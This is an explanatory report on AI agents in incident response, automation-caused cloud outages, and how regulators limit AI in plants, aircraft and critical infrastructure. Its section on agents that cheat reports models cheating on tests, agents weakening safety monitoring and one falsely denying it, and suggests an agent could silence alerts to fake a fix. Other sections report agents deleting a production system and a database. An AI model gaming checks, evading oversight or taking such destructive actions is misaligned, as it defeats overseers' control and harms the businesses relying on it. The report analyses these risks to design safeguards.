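| | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating an incident | No approval needed | No approval needed |
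| Changing infrastructure | Always needs approval | Needs approval in Review mode, but not in Autonomous mode |
| Changes it can make | Those on a list that AWS maintains, if the customer's permissions also allow them | Any that Azure's command-line tool can make, if the customer's permissions allow them |
| Sending messages | Shares findings in chat and ticketing tools | Sends emails and chat messages without approval, even in Review mode |

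AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* explains that an investigation starts automatically when a ticketing or monitoring tool reports an incident, and ends with a proposed plan. The agent could only propose changes until August 2026, when it gained the ability to make them. On its current product page, AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve", and the permissions policy for the feature, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, describes the changes as "operator-approved".

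In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the new capability three days after its release. In the first test, Takayama deleted a network rule so that an application could not reach its database. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but could not carry it out, because that operation was not on AWS's list. In the second, the agent proposed adding a missing network route. Takayama approved, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. For each approved action, the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only that operation. It also refuses some operations even after approval, such as deleting a database table or loosening the limits on its own permissions, which reduces the damage a careless approver can cause.

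These limits apply only to the Ops Agent's own actions. AWS has also published a recipe in which a finished plan automatically starts a second agent, Kiro's command-line tool, which runs without interactive prompts and is allowed to write files and execute commands. A customer who follows the recipe needs to decide where to involve a person, because this setup bypasses the first agent's approval button.

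Microsoft lets customers choose whether its agent needs approval before changing infrastructure. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a new agent starts in Review mode, in which an administrator must approve such changes. But each incident response plan has its own setting, which overrides the agent's mode and defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so customers who keep a plan's default setting go against that recommendation. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can run any command that the customer can run in Azure's tool.

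Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch to Autonomous for the patterns they always approve. If a pattern comes up five times a week, the customer will have approved 20 proposals in a row after four weeks. Even if all 20 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Some of the approved proposals may also have been wrong, because tired reviewers readily accept what an agent suggests. The customer would learn more by checking afterwards whether each remedy had worked.

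Smaller vendors make bolder claims. NeuBird's president told SiliconANGLE that the company's new agent takes the role of incident commander, the person who coordinates a response, and can roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds" under the customer's approvals (Stevens, 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*). The interview took place at an AWS conference for which SiliconANGLE's studio was a paid media partner. No person can review a patch in milliseconds, so approvals at that speed must be rules the customer set beforehand.

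### Where Claude helps and where it misleads

Palcuie, an engineer whose job is to keep Claude running, said in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk he gave in London in March 2026, that Anthropic had not automated incident response. The company might be expected to do so before anyone else, since it makes one of the leading models and has ample access to it. Palcuie had started to consult Claude before his own dashboards, but he would not let it replace the people on call.

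He divides incident response into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. He considers language models superhuman at observing because they can query every data source at once, write the queries with almost no mistakes and read thousands of lines of logs without getting bored.

Palcuie's best example is from New Year's Eve 2025, when Claude's servers began returning errors. Claude traced the errors to a bug in the image-processing code, then noticed that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, which belonged to a group of about 4,000 created at nine a minute with the same pattern of email address. The other 3,800 had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie admits that he would have reported only the bug and would not have called the team that deals with account abuse.

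The failure Palcuie describes involves a cache that stores intermediate results while Claude generates text. Without it, the servers must reprocess each conversation in full. When the cache is lost, the graphs show requests roughly doubling as errors appear, and both later fall together. Every time he showed Claude such a graph, it said demand had grown and recommended adding servers. He corrected it six or seven times. A note in its instructions can fix this case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in many others.

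The mistake is understandable, because the graph fits both explanations. A rush of new users would overload the servers and cause errors, and a lost cache would do the same by making the servers repeat old work. Telling them apart takes another measurement, such as the number of messages users sent, which would rise with a rush of new users but stay level with a lost cache. An experienced engineer knows to ask for it, but Palcuie worries that a new colleague would simply accept Claude's answer. Adding servers might even ease the symptoms for a while, which could make the wrong diagnosis look correct.

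He has seen a related problem in Claude's post-incident reports. They are readable and convincing, but they tend to settle on a single cause and leave out history that nobody wrote down, such as why a team never tested its backup database. His team now has Claude mark anything it is unsure of, and does not treat a report as official until a person has resolved every mark. He finds Claude useful, with hardly any reservations, for summarising a shift's messages for the next engineer.

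### Do newer models change the picture?

Palcuie's talk is nine months old, and models have improved a great deal since. He showed a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported in November that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown more than fivefold since the talk. However, METR's tasks are largely software work and do not include being woken to deal with a poorly understood failure in someone else's system.

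The Kiro team's experience suggests that agents can now sometimes avoid the error Palcuie described. In August, an incident on a new model looked like a general capacity shortage. The agent matched every error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5 per cent came from just two isolated groups, while the others had none. A general shortage would have affected every group. The agent then found a hidden bug in another team's software. But this is one success that the team chose to publish, and the agent had a library of playbooks. Giving a current model Palcuie's cache graphs, without the note that explains them, would be a fairer test.

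In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a podcast from late November, Nawaz Dhandala said he would now put an AI agent on call, which he would not have done six months earlier. Dhandala runs OneUptime, which sells incident software, so he has an interest in the answer. Even he wants a person to approve repairs to live services, and he would let an agent complete repairs alone only in a test environment. Darin Pope, one of the hosts, doubted that agents would safely ship their own fixes within the next few years. He gave the example of a program that crashes because a value is missing. An agent may add a line that tolerates the missing value without finding out why it is missing, which is essentially Palcuie's complaint.

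### What benchmarks can and cannot settle

ITBench, AIOpsLab and SREGym are test environments that could replace some of these anecdotes with scores. They insert faults into a running system and test whether an agent can diagnose or repair them. It is unclear how well current models do on them, and scores from 2025 would be a poor guide. Palcuie is sceptical of benchmarks that present an incident as a tidy prompt, because real incidents do not arrive that way.

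How a benchmark scores agents matters as much as the scores they get. Suppose two agents each repair 70 faults out of 100, but one hands the other 30 to an engineer with its notes, while the other applies a wrong remedy to all 30. A benchmark that counts only repairs would rate them equally, though no company would want the second agent on its live systems. Google's own tests are strict in one useful respect, since they count a remedy as correct only if it names the exact program and version to change, and give no credit for a vague suggestion to undo the last release.

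Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed 185 sources, found in searches up to late August 2026, on agents that run networks and computing services. The evidence was comparatively strong that agents can use tools to retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change a system. They concluded that proof of safety is lagging behind capability. They also warned against using evidence about one part of a system to support claims about another. For example, a good benchmark score does not establish that an agent is safe to deploy, and a reliable safety check does not show that any agent has worked successfully with that check in place. They would rather score the whole response, including whether the agent broke any rules, how well it recovered from its own mistakes and how often a person had to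 step in.

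## How do automated responses to small incidents cause large ones?

An automated response can turn a small incident into a large one if it treats the wrong fault, repeats a remedy that adds load, or conflicts with another automated process. People make these mistakes too, but a machine can make them faster and on more equipment at once. Engineers disagree about how much to restrict AI agents because of this risk.

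### Tane and Hochstein on agents as first responders

*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that companies should put AI agents on call and give them a tool to page an engineer, who would step in only when the agent "genuinely cannot figure something out". Tane's main reason is cost. Waking an engineer is expensive, so companies set alert thresholds high and miss weak signals, such as a slightly longer queue than usual. Running an agent is cheap, so a company could run thousands of checks instead of the fifty it runs now and catch problems early. Tane is building a product based on this idea.

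In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents to fix many incidents, but worries about a complex one in which the agent tries a remedy, makes things worse and tries again before anyone is awake. The engineers who eventually join would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since. They may even have to counteract an agent that keeps acting.

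The two positions differ less than they seem to. Tane wants most investigations to end in a pull request, which a person accepts or rejects. An agent that could only open pull requests could not cause the incident Hochstein describes. But Tane also allows for fixes by "automation", which don't have to wait for a person.

The main disagreement is about whether an agent will know when to ask for help. Tane assumes it will call someone when it is stuck, but an agent can be confidently wrong without being stuck. In the case Palcuie described, Claude kept recommending more servers after a cache failure and showed no sign of needing help.

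Hochstein doubts that better models will solve this. A control system has to be complex enough to handle all the conditions it may meet, but that complexity makes its behaviour harder to predict. Hochstein therefore expects agents to become less predictable as they become more capable. This is a forecast, and models could get better at recognising their own mistakes. Until there is evidence that they have, it is safer for a company to decide in advance when the agent must stop.

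### Do reliable systems fail because of their safeguards?

Hochstein's *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017) proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual intervention meant to mitigate a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a subsystem whose main purpose is to improve reliability.

Hochstein gave three examples from AWS. A 2017 outage of its S3 storage service involved a manual attempt to debug a slow billing system. In a 2015 outage, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service. A 2012 outage involved a memory leak in a program that monitored the health of other servers. The S3 example shows that people's responses can be dangerous too, so the conjecture alone is not an argument for keeping agents off call.

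Electricity grids provide stronger evidence of this pattern than the three examples, which are weak evidence because they were chosen by someone who had already noticed it. Power Magazine's *NERC* reports that automatic protection systems were a causal factor in nearly 45 per cent of the larger disturbances on the North American grid in 2007, and had contributed to every major disturbance since 1965.

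In computing, *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for failures in which a service stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade, or about 27 per cent, were of this kind. In all four, automatic retries, which normally improve reliability, kept the overload going. The full share of outages that fit the conjecture could be higher, because this figure covers only one mechanism, but the study does not show that it is more than half.

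*Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) analysed 189 public reports of incidents involving automation and found that people had to intervene in 75 per cent of them. This figure is not a failure rate for automation in general, because companies rarely publish reports about faults that software fixed in a few seconds.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) makes a better test possible. It collects 950 incident reports from five large cloud systems, with 911 root causes and 832 mitigations. Researchers could sort the reports by severity and check whether major incidents began with a response to a minor incident more often than other incidents did.

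Safeguards can be worth having even if the conjecture is right. Suppose a service would have 20 major outages in ten years without automatic recovery. Automation prevents 19 of them but causes two new ones. The service then has three outages instead of 20, although two of the three involve the automation.

### A low error rate that hid a serious fault

A responder can also underestimate an incident from the start. After AWS had dealt with most of the 2015 outage, between 0.15 and 0.25 per cent of requests to its DynamoDB database were still failing. This rate was above normal but would not usually cause trouble for customers, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, so engineers expected only some cleaning up. The next day, more customers began to complain. One part of the system was not taking its share of the traffic, and a small number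 of customers had error rates much higher than the average.

An average failure rate of 0.2 per cent can mean that every customer loses one request in 500, or that one customer in 250 loses half its requests while nobody else loses any. A severity rule based on the overall rate would treat the two cases alike.

It is unclear how often companies raise an incident's severity after first ranking it. A company can work this out from its own records, and it should do so before it lets an agent handle low-severity incidents alone. If 2 per cent of 1,000 such incidents a month turn out to be serious, the agent will work on 20 serious incidents a month without supervision. Software can recalculate the severity during an incident and withdraw the agent's permission if the severity rises. This helps only if the new calculation uses better information than the first, such as the error rate of the worst-affected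 customer, and the agent may already have acted before its permission is withdrawn.

The same case shows how a symptom can mostly disappear while the fault remains. A responder that closes an incident as soon as the alert clears is especially likely to miss the fault. Suppose a program leaks memory and runs out every six hours. An agent restarts it, waits ten minutes, confirms that memory use is normal and closes the incident. It can do this four times a day, and every check will pass.

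The remedy is separate verification, in which something other than the agent checks a different measure from the one that raised the alert. For the leak, a count of restarts per week would be enough. The weakness is that someone has to choose the right measure in advance. Huang and colleagues warn that engineers who change code or settings without understanding an overload can make it worse and cause further incidents later.

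### Retries that keep a service down

The 2015 outage began with a rule that works well when one server has a problem. Storage servers regularly queried a central service to find out which data they were responsible for, and a server that got no reply in time stopped accepting customers' requests and queried again.

At 2:19 one Sunday morning, a brief network disruption made many servers request data from a central service at once. A new feature had made some of the responses so large that they already took almost the full time allowed. The central service slowed down, more responses arrived late, and more servers withdrew and retried. The extra load then affected servers that the network disruption had not. The error rate eventually settled at about 55 per cent.

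Such an overload can outlast its cause. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A short fault creates a queue so long that requests time out before the servers reach them. The servers spend their time on these expired requests, while each user's software tries each request three times, which raises the load to 2,400 requests a second. When the fault ends, the load stays at 2,400 because nearly every request is still timing out.

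Rolling back the change that started the overload does not solve this, because the retries continue. Huang and colleagues found that retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied, and that engineers directly reduced the load in over 55 per cent of them, for example by turning requests away. *Analyzing metastable failures*, a paper by Amazon researchers, adds that handling errors can also sustain an overload, and that the overload can spread to other services.

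An AI agent that keeps restarting servers can have a similar effect, because each restart takes away capacity and may empty a cache. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk, and it also makes sense because repeated failure is evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose an agent's diagnosis is right 90 per cent of the time, the right remedy works on 80 per cent of attempts, and a wrong remedy never works.

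| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the diagnosis is right | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 72% |
| 1 | 64% | 51% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% |

A second attempt is reasonable here, but a third would probably waste time and add load. Bilal and colleagues propose giving each level of autonomy an execution budget and checks that the agent cannot bypass. The budget should cover the whole system, because if one fault opens 200 incidents, a limit of two server restarts per incident still permits 400 restarts. The budget should also count different remedies together, so that the agent cannot reset the count by switching remedies.

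An automatic stop that freezes the agent and asks a person what to do is safer than one that reverses any action after which errors increase, because the right remedy can also increase errors for a time. In the 2015 DynamoDB outage, engineers first tried to add capacity to the central service, but it was too busy to accept their commands. At 5:06 they decided to pause all requests to it, which let it recover. The pause made errors much worse in another AWS service, which handles message queues, until DynamoDB came back at 7:10, so an automatic reversal could have undone the pause too early.

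### Two automated processes in conflict

On 19 October 2025, two copies of an automated program that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records brought down the service in AWS's Northern Virginia region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Computers use DNS records to turn a name into a network address.

One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. The copies run independently in separate locations so that updates can continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use.

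That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and then began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's record and replaced the new plan with its old one, because it relied on a check that had been correct when it started but was now out of date. The second Enactor's clean-up process deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and this left the record empty. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

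| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB loses its addresses |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the addresses, but the system that manages AWS's physical servers becomes overloaded |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work to that system and start restarting parts of it |
| 5:28 am | New virtual servers start to launch again, but their network settings arrive late |
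| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects that health checks are failing on load balancers |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of capacity |
| 2:20 pm | The disruption ends |

Engineers took 2 hours and 37 minutes to restore the addresses, but the consequences lasted almost 12 hours longer, partly because recovery caused an overload. The system that manages physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work.

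The obvious way to prevent the original conflict is to check again immediately before each change and to lock the record so that only one program can alter it at a time. But all three Enactors would then depend on the lock, and AWS had kept them independent so that one failure could not stop them all. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans.

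AI agents can run into the same timing problem even when a person approves their actions. Suppose an engineer gives an agent approval at 2:00 to take one group of servers out of service. At 2:05 another agent removes a second group, and at 2:10 the first agent removes its group. Each removal was safe when someone checked it, but the two together may leave too little capacity. A gateway like Google's can check for such conflicts if it does so at the moment of the action and every agent has to go through it.

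### One error across many servers

Later in the October outage, automation took healthy equipment out of service because one misleading signal affected many machines. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across servers, and a separate system checks the health of both. The health-check system was bringing new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. The system removed this equipment and returned it when the next check succeeded. This repeated switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service.

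Engineers ended the connection errors by disabling the failover, which returned all the healthy equipment to service. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

Such a limit protects against false signals but can do harm when the signals are true. Suppose 100 servers each run at 60 per cent of their capacity. If automation wrongly removes 40 of them, the other 60 have to run at 100 per cent. With a limit of 20 removals, the remaining 80 run at 75 per cent. But if 50 servers are broken, the same limit leaves 30 broken ones among the 80 in use, and more than a third of requests may fail. The company needs to call a person when the automation reaches its limit, because the automation cannot distinguish false signals from true ones at that point.

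Urgency makes such limits harder to keep. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reported in November that IT teams were rushing to fix security flaws found by AI, and that some of the patches had caused system failures. Installing a patch on a few machines first would reveal many of these problems, but would leave the other machines open to attack for longer.

### What happened with Kiro in December 2025?

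Press reports have blamed an AI agent for one AWS disruption, but Amazon disputes that explanation. The Financial Times reported that a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises that report, AWS's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and nobody was required to review their changes. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the Financial Times's unnamed sources as saying that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

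Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

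The two explanations of the December event are compatible. Wrong access settings can explain why Kiro was able to delete the system, but not why it chose deletion to resolve the issue, which Amazon's reply does not address. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production systems. According to Somarouthu, by August 2026 the Kiro team's own incident agent had read-only access to data in the team's accounts.

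Amazon's later outages are even harder to attribute. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

In a separate case in April, a coding agent called Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). No engineer could realistically have triggered an emergency stop in that time. To guard against actions this fast, the company has to deny the agent permission to delete the database or keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.

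Outages caused by AI-written code are a different problem. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organisations had experienced them. These outages give incident responders more work, but they are not evidence of how well an agent responds to an incident. None of these cases quite matches Hochstein's prediction, since none clearly involves an agent that kept making an incident worse while trying to fix it.

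### Agents that cheat or weaken their monitoring

An agent can also appear to succeed without doing the job. Gray Swan, a security company, tests for this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026, the best model cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and the worst in 62.8 per cent. These rates come from 25 test scenarios and may not carry over to incident response, but they vary enough that a company should test the model it plans to use.

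In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

An agent responding to an incident could cheat by silencing an alert or loosening a health check instead of repairing the service, which would make the incident appear to be over. The agent should therefore be unable to change the alerts and checks that measure its work, and a separate program should determine whether the incident is closed. That program can still be wrong if it relies on the same data as the agent, and attackers can falsify the logs that an agent reads.

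### When must the agent call a person?

Hochstein's scenario depends on people joining the response too late, so the most direct countermeasure is forced escalation. Software outside the agent pages an engineer when a fixed condition is met, whether or not the agent requests help. The condition could be a second failed attempt, a rise in severity or a time limit.

Suppose an agent resolves 90 of 100 incidents within ten minutes and would keep working on the other ten for an hour. If it pages an engineer at the start of every incident, it sends 100 pages, 90 of them unnecessary. If it waits ten minutes, it sends ten, and the engineer joins each of those incidents 50 minutes earlier than if the agent had worked alone for the full hour. The right delay depends on how quickly an incident can become serious. Ten minutes may be fine for one slow server but too long for a failure like DynamoDB's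 on that Sunday in 2015. By 2:37, 18 minutes after the network disruption, its error rate was already far above anything in the previous three years.

The page should also end the agent's permission to make changes, so that its changes do not conflict with the engineer's. The agent can keep its read access and explain what it has tried. However, stopping an agent halfway through a repair may leave the service in a worse state than letting it finish, for example if it has moved traffic away from one group of servers but has not yet added capacity to another. The company can reduce this risk by making the agent work in steps that each leave the service stable, and by stopping it only between steps. Some repairs cannot be divided this way, and an agent should not start one unless an engineer is already there to take over.

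## How far may AI act in plants, aircraft and critical infrastructure?

AI may advise people almost anywhere, and it already controls part of at least one chemical plant, but regulators are reluctant to let it serve as the safeguard that prevents a serious accident. The official positions use different scales, so they are easier to compare when sorted by what the AI does. At the petrol tank, AI could advise the operator that a delivery is likely to overrun. It could control the inlet valve during normal filling, with a separate trip still in place. Or it could replace the trip, leaving no other automatic system to stop the petrol if the AI made a mistake.

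### Advising an operator

In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies place predictive models close to the equipment, where they might detect early signs of a failing pump, and language models mostly in office networks, where they work on data exported from the plant. It is unclear how far language-model agents have since moved into alarm handling in control rooms.

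CISA prefers that a plant send data out to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to the plant's network. With this setup, the AI can still give bad advice, but it can't directly operate equipment such as valves.

Developers are also building advisers for pilots. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes FOR-DEC AI, a system that helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, leaves every decision to the pilot. It might have helped the crew of Air France 447, who had minutes to recognise a stall, but only if it had not relied on the aircraft's frozen speed probes.

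An AI system that only gives advice can still be dangerous. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts uses of AI by how autonomous the AI is and by the consequence of failure.

| | Failure has little or no effect on safety | Failure could seriously affect safety |
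|---|---|---|
| AI helps a person decide | The most flexibility | Someone must check the output thoroughly before acting on it |
| AI decides, with or without supervision | The AI needs regular upkeep, and people may have less time to correct it | The AI must work properly, or a more robust system must contain its failures |

An AI use can also be more dangerous than it first appears. In the regulators' example, an AI system studies maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends skipping some of the work. The turbine trips more often, which causes more reactor shutdowns and puts unnecessary demands on the reactor's safety systems. A person could approve every recommendation without noticing the problem, because each skipped task looks harmless.

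The regulators also worry about automation bias, described earlier, in which people assume the machine is always right. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI against an independent source, such as another sensor or their own senses.

### A distillation tower under AI control

Operators at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, now owned by ENEOS Materials, used to adjust two valves on a distillation tower about every 15 minutes. The tower purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The operators had to keep its liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, a problem that conventional control had not fully solved.

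Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how ENEOS gave an AI control in stages. The AI used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, from the control-system maker Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It was first trained on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers sent it back for more training if they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand, and after that the AI controlled the valves directly.

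In its first long test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controlled the tower for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the companies had agreed to adopt the AI officially after almost a year of operation. In that time it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. According to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, it has now run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Sakura is a satisfied customer who was speaking at Yokogawa's own conference, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage.

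Most of the plant's protection stayed outside the AI model, which Sakura said "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems remained active. Operators could switch it off and return to conventional control.

That arrangement matters because, even if the AI had caused no dangerous disturbances in those four years, the true rate could be as high as one every 16 months, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in ten years would take 30 years without a disturbance, using the same model throughout. This uncertainty is acceptable for a plant's normal control if independent safeguards can handle the failures, but not for the safeguards themselves.

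The job was also narrow. The AI adjusted two valves towards a fixed goal, so engineers could limit its outputs with simple rules. An AI agent that can run arbitrary commands has many more ways to do harm, so the tower's record is weak evidence of how safe such an agent would be.

### What should surround an AI controller?

CISA advises companies to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly for some equipment. It also warns that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. At ENEOS, no person approves each adjustment, so the AI has the kind of control CISA wants companies to limit. But CISA does not call for a ban, and the tower has many of the protections it recommends. CISA also wants companies to log the AI's actions under the AI's own identity and to define when a process should return to conventional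 control, for example if the AI's performance falls below a threshold.

The nuclear regulators recommend that conventional systems restrict an AI system's inputs and outputs. If every output that gets through is safe, the company can trust the restrictions without having to trust the AI. This principle is good but easy to apply too narrowly. Suppose a limiter lets an AI controller fill the petrol tank at any rate up to 500 cubic metres an hour. Every permitted rate is safe for a minute, but any rate above zero will eventually overfill the tank. The limiter has to account for the tank's level and the total delivered as well as the current rate. MCAS on the 737 MAX had a similar weakness because it limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total.

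Companies should also track how often the AI relies on the safeguards around it. Suppose an AI controller lets the tank get too full once a year, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years on average. If an updated model makes the same mistake every month, the tank overflows about once in 83 years, with the same alarm and trip. A rise in successful trips is therefore a warning about the AI, even if each trip prevents an accident.

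The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it has. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and its March 2024 concept paper gives more detail on who can intervene.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | AI informs or advises, and a person decides and acts |
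| 2 | AI can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3 | AI has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or nobody involved (3B) |

EASA's Level 2 covers much of what this section calls control within limits, but EASA's scale depends on the person's power to intervene, while ENEOS also relied on interlocks that work without human intervention. An AI system could therefore qualify as Level 2 and still be unsafe if a pilot has too little time to use the override.

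### Serving as the safety function

Engineers can rely on a safety instrumented system, such as the tank's trip, partly because they can estimate how often it will fail. The nuclear regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Without a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the component, a cautious analyst can't give it any credit in a layer-of-protection analysis, however well it seems to work.

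Testing can help, but it does not solve this problem. An AI system might complete the 299 failure-free tests needed to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 in an afternoon of simulated emergencies. But the result would apply only to emergencies like the simulated ones, and the company would need to test again after changing the model. The nuclear regulators doubt that testing alone can ever give significant assurance, because most AI systems have too many internal states to test.

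CISA takes the firmest position on language models, saying they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The models can produce plausible but false information, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. A conventional trip is valuable because it is predictable. A technician can raise the sensor reading to the limit and expect the same response every time.

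EASA limits AI according to how critical the component is. In the March 2024 paper, it said it would initially refuse AI in components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, which broadly correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. It would accept models that learn without labelled examples only at a much lower level. EASA expects to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

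In June, EASA (2026) released the latest draft of its concept paper, which covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning for the first time. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, the draft would let some systems meet a lower assurance level if they make flying safer overall, though never where failure would be catastrophic. The reasoning resembles the case for Auto GCAS, the system that pulls an F-16 up at the last second.

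The nuclear regulators also leave room for exceptions. Their example is AI that handles hazardous material inside a sealed glove box in place of workers. The risk of it damaging the box may be negligible compared with the benefit of reducing the workers' radiation dose. But where failure would be very serious, the regulators expect companies to find AI "very challenging to justify".

Technical standards have offered limited help so far. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024, but a technical report does not set requirements. CISA observes that international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment. The nuclear regulators suggest starting from existing safety standards, identifying which parts do not fit AI, and covering the gaps with conventional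 systems or additional AI techniques.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to SAIG, the oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the AI's autonomy and the context. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely.

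Built-in constraints that the AI cannot override are required only "where appropriate", as In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* notes. Article 26 separately requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, authority means that they can overrule the system without asking permission.

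Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action in advance, so a company could plausibly comply by giving someone a veto, or by notifying someone who still has time to reverse the action. End-to-end resolution is harder to reconcile with Article 14, because nobody can override an irreversible action that they learn about after the incident is closed. mefby reports that EASA's draft includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy Article 14, which calls for oversight by natural persons.

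### When is AI in critical infrastructure high-risk?

AI can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it falls within a use listed in Annex III. As adopted in 2024, that list includes safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product-safety law requires an outside body to assess that product.

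The Act's explanatory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It is less clear whether an AI system that schedules pumps to save electricity is a safety component, because the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property.

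Annex III does not list every dangerous site. A European petrol depot, or a chemical plant like the one in Yokkaichi, would not qualify just by handling flammable chemicals. AI used there might still count as high-risk through the product route, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment.

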